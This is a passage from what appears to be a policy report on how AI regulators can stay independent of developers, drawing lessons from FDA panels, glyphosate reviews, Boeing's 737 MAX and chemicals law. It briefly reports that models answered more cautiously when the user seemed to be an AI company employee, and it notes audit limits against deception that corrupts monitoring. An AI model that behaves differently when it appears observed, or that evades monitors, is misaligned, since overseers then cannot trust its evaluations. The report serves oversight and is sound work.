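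Before an FDA advisory panel met to consider whether pharmacies should be allowed to compound seven peptides, FDA staff recommended against all seven. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that some officials also raised concerns about the new panel members' commercial interests. In the days before the meeting, the FDA added academics with no connection to the industry to the panel, according to PBS's *Day 2 of FDA advisory panel meeting to consider use of peptides*. The panel narrowly backed six of the seven peptides. Pharmacies still can't legally make them unless the FDA accepts the advice and changes its rules, according to AJMC's *FDA Panel Backs 6 Peptides for Compounding* (2026).

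The FDA's own specialists understood the evidence well enough to oppose the panel in public. An agency without such staff would have had only the panel's recommendation, and the narrow majority in favour would have looked like a reasonable basis for a decision.

At the end of September, the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members. Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and HHS has named Sara Brenner as the replacement (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). She is the agency's third leader of the year, so the revival of the committees may not last.

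### Pesticide panels and the glyphosate dispute

US pesticide law has provided for a Scientific Advisory Panel since 1975. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appoints the panel's permanent members, but only from candidates nominated by two government science bodies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The EPA adds specialists for particular meetings and writes the questions for the panel. The panel's meetings are public, and the EPA does not have to follow its advice.

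In December 2016 the EPA asked the panel to review its conclusion that the weedkiller glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. Before the meeting, a pesticide industry association complained that Peter Infante, an epidemiologist chosen for the panel, was biased, and the EPA dropped him. The remaining members disagreed about the cancer evidence, and some thought the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing it. The EPA kept its conclusion. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the human health part of the EPA's decision, relying partly on the panel's criticism to identify weaknesses in the agency's analysis.

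The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) appoints outside scientists to its panels after an open call. The panels adopt opinions in their own name, and EFSA can also examine questions on its own initiative. But its pesticide panel mostly works on methods and general problems. For individual pesticides, a national agency drafts an assessment report from the manufacturer's application, and EFSA then organises a review by its own staff and experts from the member states.

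In 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, relying on a health assessment drafted by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In 2019 Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group that campaigned against glyphosate, compared the draft with the manufacturers' application. Members of the European Parliament had commissioned the comparison. They found that the institute had copied about half of the text in the chapters on published health studies from the application without attribution. The copied text included the manufacturers' criticisms of independent studies and their account of how they had assessed the literature, which the institute presented as its own method.

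The institute replied that this was normal practice, and that its staff had checked the original studies and kept the manufacturers' wording where they agreed with it. That may be true, and copied text can be accurate, but the experts who reviewed the draft could not tell which judgments the institute had reached itself.

A panel is useful mainly because its members are unlikely to make the same mistake, and relying on a shared text can undermine this. Suppose 11 members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on one document, which is sound in four cases out of five and misleading in the fifth. Each member is right 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. The members are still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is now right only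 about 81% of the time, because it is wrong in about 92% of the cases where the document is misleading.

The dispute contributed to new EU rules, which took effect in 2021. Companies must notify EFSA of safety studies before starting them, and EFSA publishes the studies except for confidential details. For the next review of glyphosate, four countries shared the drafting. EFSA again found no critical concerns in this more open process, although that doesn't excuse the earlier copying. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years in 2023.

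An AI agency could avoid the same dispute with little effort by marking every passage in its panel's briefing paper that comes from the developer. Software can find these passages in seconds. The agency could also give some panel members the 300 logs before they see the developer's summary.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The Commission invited applications for its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts between June and September 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says their backgrounds include frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models.

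The AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office must manage any remaining conflicts. The panel publishes its opinions and the records of its hearings but does not disclose companies' confidential information.

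The panel must ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, and the Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its work. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would give them much closer access.

The panel's most unusual power is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Commission can then choose whether to investigate, including by evaluating the model. Having 60 more people looking for problems could help the AI Office notice them, although panel membership isn't a full-time job.

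The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert by early December 2026. It had existed for only six months, so this is weak evidence about whether its members will use the power.

| Panel | Who appoints it | What it sees | Who sets the questions | Effect of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | FDA or its parent department | Briefing papers from the company and the FDA | FDA | Not binding; usually followed |
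| US pesticide panel | EPA, from outside nominations | EPA's assessment and the studies behind it | EPA | Not binding; courts may cite it |
| EFSA panels | EFSA | Applications and published research | Mostly the Commission, sometimes EFSA | Not binding on the Commission |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Commission | What the AI Office shares or requests for it | AI Office, plus the panel's own alerts | An alert may lead to an investigation |

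### Experts with ties to developers

Requiring independence excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models, because they work for the companies that build them. Academics may also depend on those companies for research money, computing power or access to models. An agency that rejects everyone with ties to these companies could end up with a panel whose members have never seen a serious attack on a model's safeguards.

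Drug regulators have faced the same problem, and their experience provides some evidence about how much conflicts of interest matter. At 221 FDA drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004, 28% of the members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but the FDA excluded only 1% of the members. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings examined, but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

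Some ties seem to matter much more than others. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Suppose that a member with no ties has a 50% chance of siding with the company. The study's odds ratios would then imply these chances for other members:

| Member's financial ties | Chance of siding with the company |
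|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The company and its competitors | 54% (not a significant difference) |
| The company only | 60% |
| A seat on the company's advisory board, and none on a competitor's | 83% |

These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its products. The reason hardly matters to an agency choosing a panel, since an advisory board member is likely to favour the company either way.

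Excluding experts with the strongest ties to the developer under review, known as *recusal*, is a good start. An agency could bar anyone who advises that developer or owns its shares, but accept people who have worked with several developers. This would keep more of the available expertise than banning everyone with ties.

*Disclosure* costs an agency less but is also less effective. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

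Disclosure rules can also miss indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the non-scientists on FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that drug companies funded. At 11% of meetings, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. Many of these links were not disclosed at the meetings. An AI agency should ask about research grants, free computing and donations to a member's institute, as well as personal income.

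An agency could also pair an expert who has ties to the developer with one who has ties to a rival or a critical organisation. Each would write an opinion before seeing the other's. Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties to both sides is mildly encouraging, but it concerns individuals rather than pairs.

*Cooling-off periods* make experts wait after leaving a company before they can join a panel. EFSA generally requires two years. Someone who left an AI developer two years ago will have missed several generations of models, and much of their knowledge may be out of date. A shorter wait before giving general advice, with a longer ban on judging their former employer's submissions, would let panels use more of that knowledge while it is current.

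Agencies can also hear from experts with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. FDA committees include a non-voting industry representative, and EFSA can invite experts with conflicts to answer questions without taking part in its conclusions. For the example filing, the engineer who built the safeguards could answer the panel's questions and leave before it deliberated.

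## Regulatory capture and the independence of reviewers

An agency can appoint a panel with no ties to a developer and still favour the industry, because it usually writes the panel's questions and decides what to do with the advice. A decision that suits a company may be right, though people often call the agency "captured" for making it.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars. The companies then have a much stronger reason to lobby for it than almost any customer has to lobby against it. Capture can therefore produce too much regulation as well as too little. A large AI developer might welcome a million-dollar testing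 requirement that a smaller rival couldn't afford.

Almost every rule benefits some company, so Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, then show that the regulator moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry acted to bring this about.

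Suppose an agency accepts the example filing. That suits the developer, but the safeguards may be good. If they are weak, the agency has failed the public, though perhaps only because nobody on its staff could spot the 240 repeated attempts. It would be capture if, for example, the developer had successfully lobbied for a rule that stopped the agency from asking for the logs.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. A weakly captured agency needs better protection from industry influence, and closing it would leave the public worse off.

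### Rewards and later jobs

A company can influence reviewers by offering them something they want, such as a future job. Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reports that the doctors Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) looked up the careers of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They found that 27 were still in the job, two had other posts at the agency, and 15 had left to work or consult for drug companies. They relied on public sources such as LinkedIn and couldn't trace the other 11.

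Prasad worried that reviewers who expected to work in industry later might be more agreeable, but the study found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. The study could hardly have detected impropriety, because it counted jobs and did not compare decisions. A reviewer may approve a good drug on its merits and later join a drug company because few other employers need the same knowledge. To show that the prospect of a job affected decisions, a researcher would have to compare how reviewers who later left and those who stayed handled similar applications.

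Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and found that those who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning difficult ones impressed future employers. An AI tester who breaks a developer's safeguards may likewise become more attractive to that developer. The movement of staff between agencies and industry, known as the *revolving door*, is therefore a warning sign about an institution but doesn't prove misconduct by anyone in it. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, makes the same distinction.

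### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

An industry can also pay the agency as a whole. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to decide 90% of applications within six months for the most important drugs and within 12 months (later ten) for most others. Companies paid for 27% of the FDA's drug review budget in 1993 and 75% in 2017, according to ProPublica figures cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

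The source of funding for review staff may matter less than critics assume. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding for staff affected review times much more than its source did. But the study did not measure the quality of decisions.

Deadlines are a bigger concern because missing them could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that deadlines changed when the agency acted. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth month after it became ten. Before 1993, approvals did not bunch in either month.

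Researchers and the FDA disagree about whether drugs approved at the last minute were less safe. In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, one official objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The two sides may therefore have been sorting the drugs differently.

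Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could change the result. If four of the 13 cases dropped out, the rates would be 10% and 5%, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

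In a sample of 337 drugs, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. A group including the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, corrected for both and found no robust or statistically significant relationship.

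Officials may also hurry for reasons unrelated to fees. Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December and at the end of the month, although no particular policy created these informal deadlines (described in a Cato Institute research brief, 2021).

Even if the FDA's deadlines caused harm, they would only partly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Drug companies bargained for the deadlines, but so did patients' groups, and earlier access to good drugs may have helped more people than the rushed approvals hurt. An AI agency that charges developers for reviews can still learn from the dispute by making sure it never loses money when a review takes longer.

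### Shared outlooks and unreadable filings

Reviewers who want nothing from a company can still come to see its product as the company does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. He argues that it happens because regulators identify with the people they regulate, respect their status and know them socially.

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab may be an example of regulatory capture. Agency officials seem to have planned the approval with representatives of Biogen, the drug's manufacturer. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* accepts that the episode fits the usual story of capture, but argues that capture does not fully describe how the FDA and the industry deal with each other. The officials may simply have believed, as many Alzheimer's researchers did, that clearing amyloid from the brain would help.

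Showing the same evidence to people who haven't worked with the company can help a regulator tell whether its reviewers were persuaded by the evidence or had come to share the company's outlook. One of the FDA's statisticians and nearly all of its advisory panel found the evidence for aducanumab unconvincing. This suggests that working closely with Biogen affected the officials' judgment, although they may also have given more weight to patients' lack of other treatments.

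A company can also overwhelm an agency with information, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, so companies have no reason to be brief. Groups with less money give up, and the agency hears mostly from the industry. Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry sent more than 80% of the comments, while public interest groups sent about 4%.

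Industry may send the most comments because it knows the most about its own factories, and an agency that agrees with those comments may be right. The German institute that copied manufacturers' text on glyphosate made a similar defence. An auditor could test it by picking copied passages at random and asking which original records the staff had checked and what they had found.

AI developers could easily overwhelm a small agency with documents. If each of the 300 logs in the example filing ran to 50 pages, reading them all at a page a minute would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The agency could require an index, read a random sample, and refuse to start its review until the filing was usable.

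### Pressure on chemical reviewers

Political interference is a separate problem from capture. A government may want a favourable review for its own reasons, such as economic growth or rivalry with another country, even if no company has asked for one. Keeping reviewers away from industry does not prevent this interference.

Regulatory capture and reviewers' lack of independence can be hard to separate, as they were in the EPA's programme for reviewing new chemicals. In 2021 several of its scientists complained that managers had pressed them to make chemicals look safer than they were. They said managers had encouraged them to delete evidence of harms such as cancer and miscarriage from their assessments, and that managers had sometimes deleted it themselves.

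The EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in 2023 that the programme lacked complete guidance for making consistent and transparent decisions. In September 2024 the inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists for raising scientific disagreements.

These findings are serious, but they don't establish that the EPA approved dangerous chemicals or that chemical companies caused the pressure. The programme had a backlog, and both companies and political appointees wanted faster decisions. Managers may have been trying to please either group, or may have thought the scientists were too cautious. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of what the companies did.

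An agency can protect its reviewers from pressure without establishing who is behind it. An AI agency could apply the record-keeping rules of good laboratory practice to its own assessments. A manager could still overrule a reviewer who doubted the 300 attempts, but the agency would keep a record of the reviewer's doubts and the manager's reasons.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Regulators with too few staff sometimes let the applicant do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. When an international review examined the arrangement in 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing unit it oversaw had about 1,500 people.

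By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to that unit. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change or understand what it meant. The software relied on one sensor at a time. After false readings activated it, two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

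In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A congressional investigation also found a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The crashes fit Carpenter and Moss's test better than the chemical case does, because Boeing's deception was deliberate and weakened the FAA's review. The delegation is harder to classify. Boeing lobbied for more of it, but Congress and the FAA had their own reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the agency couldn't afford to hire an equivalent staff.

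AI agencies have the same reason to delegate. An agency that lets a developer run most of its own tests could still decide which safeguards are critical and require the developer to report any later change to those safeguards. The company in the example filing could then not weaken a filter after the 300 attempts and still rely on the earlier result. In 2020 Congress placed similar limits on the FAA, which must now review new safety-critical features before it delegates their approval.

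### Testers who need permission

AI testers outside government depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that testers need to stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model, so they may feel pressure to soften criticism or omit findings. Developers also negotiate the terms of each evaluation privately. Anthropic, for example, kept the right to veto publication of METR's review of Opus 4.6.

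It is hard to know how often testers give in to this pressure, because the public doesn't see the criticisms they leave out. METR has criticised Anthropic harshly without losing its access, but one developer's response is weak evidence of how others would treat a critic.

The small number of specialists creates another form of dependence. The Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how California should implement SB 53 has 13 authors. It discloses that one has since joined Anthropic, two have joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and one has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. That adviser and one of the 13 authors also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

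Governments and companies both want the few people who understand frontier AI policy, so these moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased. But an official judging a submission may well have worked with the person who wrote it, or may hope to work with them later.

Placing evaluators inside companies would bring them closer still. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and promised evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends with the staff and then find them harder to criticise.

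Working inside a company might change how models respond to evaluators. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator should still run some tests as an ordinary customer.

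### The US testing centre and the White House

CAISSI is more exposed to politicians than to companies. Two former officials disclosed its staff's informal reporting to a White House office, speaking anonymously to protect people still working there. ABC News reports that critics fear the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

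The earlier restrictions cut off the centre's contact with the public and kept it from attending meetings with other agencies, according to a CNN story on KEYT's website. Some officials wanted to send testing through the National Security Agency, and others suggested moving the centre to another department or into the White House.

None of this proves capture. The government may have had security reasons for withholding results about models that are good at hacking, and elected leaders are entitled to decide what to do about a risk. The danger is that they might also decide what the tests found. This would look much more like capture if the companies had asked the government to withhold the results, but there is no public evidence that they did. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

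CAISI has little legal protection against such pressure because, as Transformer points out, its responsibilities are not set out in law. A statute could list its duties, give its director a fixed term and require it to publish a summary of each test by a set date. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but they would have to break or change the law to stop publication altogether.

### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

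Under the US accord, each developer hires its own external auditor. The same arrangement has repeatedly failed in finance. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, with 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

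The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors report differently when the company no longer chooses and pays them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding audit than the accord does. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims using confidential information and examine the whole company as well as particular models. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

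| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practice, selective reporting of tests | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
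| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Unknown methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor reviewing the example filing would mostly accept the company's account of the 300 attempts and run some attacks of its own. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the attempts and might discover that the company had filed only its best round of testing. An AAL-3 auditor would have been monitoring the company during the testing.

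The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

They also propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Auditors would have to wait before moving between auditing and a job at a developer, and would keep auditing separate from consulting. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. A public-interest body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, as one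 does for the auditors of American public companies.

Some of these rules would be hard to apply in such a small industry. Financial auditors are often limited to earning 10% or 15% of their revenue from any one client. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the US accord would get about 17% of its revenue from each, if all six paid the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other clients.

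Who pays the auditors is the largest unsolved problem. The proposal would require someone other than the developer to pay at AAL-3, but not at the two lower levels. It discusses payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy but does not choose one. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

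### The case for public reviewers

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that most governments can't hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and that private auditing stops any one institution from gaining too much control over AI. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could be hired as auditors, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

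Public reviewers don't need to please a client, and a legislature can give them powers that no contract provides. They can use secret intelligence about likely attackers and pass their findings directly to officials who can act on them. AISI has shown that a government can hire strong technical staff. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect that the highest assurance level would need government involvement.

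However, one political decision can silence a public reviewer, as happened at CAISSI. Private auditors in several organisations are harder to silence all at once, though their clients can pressure them separately. A government could combine public and private review by having a public body choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and keep enough skilled staff to repeat part of their work. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in New York's law.

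### What distance from industry costs

Audit teams, like expert panels, can lose much of their expertise if they exclude everyone with ties to developers. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies they have worked for, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees answer narrow technical questions for an audit that someone else leads.

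Reviewers also need to talk to the people who built the model. Chiodo dislikes embedding but still insists that auditors need "access to people, primarily", because a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its first account of how it had trained its models. A reviewer who kept a strict distance would have had to accept the original version.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, where they can walk around and question staff. They keep some independence from the plant because the commission pays them and moves them on after at most seven years. AI changes too quickly for seven-year postings, but an agency could rotate embedded reviewers between developers every year or so. It could also have a colleague who has never worked inside the company read their conclusions before it accepts them.

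## Deciding when the review leaves doubt

Reviewers can be independent of the developer, see all its records and still finish unsure. Suppose an agency finds that 240 of the 300 attempts in the example filing repeated one trick. It then hires a red team, which fails to break the safeguards in two weeks. The agency has good reason to doubt the filing's conclusion but can't prove it false. Whether the developer can release the model now depends on who has the *burden of proof*, the duty to convince the other side. If the developer has it, the model stays off the market until the developer produces better evidence, but if the agency has it, the release can go ahead.

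An agency with limited technical capacity will often still have doubts after its review, so who bears the burden of proof can affect the outcome more than the review does. Drug and chemical laws have placed this burden differently, with very different results.

### Who must prove what

Since 1962 American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and wait for the FDA's approval. An unanswered doubt counts against the drug, even if nobody has shown that it harms anyone.

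For most other new chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) put the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began manufacturing and hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could start.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the principle "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data, with more data required for larger amounts. ECHA checks that each file is complete, but companies don't have to wait for it to assess the quality of the data, which it does later for some files.

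| Rule | What the company must do first | If the agency does nothing | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, since 1962 | Prove safety and effectiveness | No sale | No sale |
| US new chemicals, 1976–2016 | Give 90 days' notice | Sale goes ahead | Sale usually goes ahead |
| US new chemicals, since 2016 | Give notice and wait for a decision | No sale | EPA must restrict or block the chemical |
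| EU chemicals, REACH | File the required data | Sale goes ahead once the file is complete | Sale goes ahead, but ECHA can order more tests |

### Chemicals without safety data

Under the 1976 law, companies had little reason to test their chemicals. A test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, puts the share with no test data at 67% and the share with no data on harm to wildlife and plants at more than 95%.

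The EPA filled the gap by using computer models to compare each new chemical with similar, tested ones, and gave only about 20% of notices a full review. The models' accuracy varied. In one study of polymers, they predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about a quarter of the time when predicting effects on algae growth. Officials believed the models were more likely to raise false alarms than to miss dangers, though the EPA had not validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use.

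The EPA's review still led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%, by GAO's count. In over 1,600 of these cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials said they planned to require tests or restrictions. Some of the withdrawn chemicals may have been harmless products that wouldn't have earned back the cost of testing.

The EPA had much more trouble with the 62,000 chemicals already on sale when it began its reviews in 1979. To order tests, it first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. But it often needed test results to make the first finding. By 2005 it had reviewed about 2% of these chemicals and required tests for fewer than 200.

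In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Countries had agreed that even a first screening required six basic kinds of information. Only 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43% had none. Most may well have been harmless, but the agency couldn't tell which ones from the public data.

Even strong evidence of harm has not always been enough to sustain a ban. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

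### What the 2016 reform changed

In 2016 Congress barred companies from manufacturing a new chemical until the EPA has made a formal decision about its risk. Previously, they could proceed if the agency did not act. If the EPA has too little information for a decision, it must now restrict the chemical or keep it off the market. Congress still did not require companies to submit a minimum set of test results when they notify the EPA of a new chemical.

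GAO found that the EPA completed its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. For *New Chemicals Program* (2025), GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 of them complained of delays, which they blamed partly on too few staff and too little expertise. Six said the delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. This could make the public less safe if the older chemical is more harmful. GAO did not check all of the companies' accounts, and 19 companies can't represent the whole industry, but the data on missed deadlines come from the EPA's own records.

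Shifting the burden therefore changed who suffers when an agency is short of staff. Before 2016 the public bore the risk of chemicals that the EPA had not examined properly, but since then companies and their customers have had to wait for its reviews. The rule is still in dispute. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that over 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate in August not to weaken the law.

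### What European officials found in the files

REACH produced far more data than the American law, but many files had gaps. *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH* (Ylä-Mononen, 2018) reports that ECHA checked 1,952 files between 2008 and 2017. Of these checks, 1,342 (69%) led to a draft decision against the company, typically asking for missing information. ECHA had checked only 4.6% of all registrations by then. In 2016, 183 new checks produced 168 requests for more data, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

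These rates probably overstate the problem, because ECHA looks for files that seem likely to have gaps. Its checks can't reveal how many of the other files would fail.

The most common faults were that companies had skipped required tests without a proper justification, or had inferred a substance's safety from tests of a similar one without showing that the two were similar enough. AI safety submissions have similar faults, such as when a developer relies on tests of a previous model to support claims about a new one.

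Companies usually supplied missing data when ECHA demanded it. Between 2012 and 2017, ECHA recorded 692 cases in which a company met the deadline for supplying data after a compliance check, and 114 in which it didn't. In 2019 the agency's legal target for checks rose from 5% of files to 20%. By 2023 it had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21%, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

How well the rule works also depends on enforcement at the border. In an inspection project reported by EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, inspectors who caught faulty products before they cleared customs almost always turned them away or made the importer correct the problem first. The project concluded that importers need to learn about their REACH duties before they import anything.

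### What a weak review is worth

Suppose 1,000 companies each file a safety submission for one product, and 50 of the products are unsafe. The reviewers are not very good. They object to 30 of the unsafe products (60%) and 190 of the safe ones (20%). They pass the other 780, including 20 that are unsafe.

A product that passes has a 20 in 780 chance of being unsafe, or about 2.6%, down from 5% before the review. A product that draws an objection has a 30 in 220 chance, or about 14%. The review gives the agency useful information about both groups, but most of the objections are mistaken.

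The burden of proof decides what happens to the 220 products that reviewers object to. If an objection is enough to keep a product off the market, the agency stops 30 unsafe products and holds up 190 safe ones. If the agency must prove danger, it might succeed for ten of the 30, and 40 of the 50 unsafe products would go on sale. Better reviewers wouldn't help much if the agency still had to prove danger. If they caught 80% of the unsafe products and could still prove a third of those cases, the agency would stop about 13 instead of ten, while acting on objections alone would stop 30 with the current reviewers.

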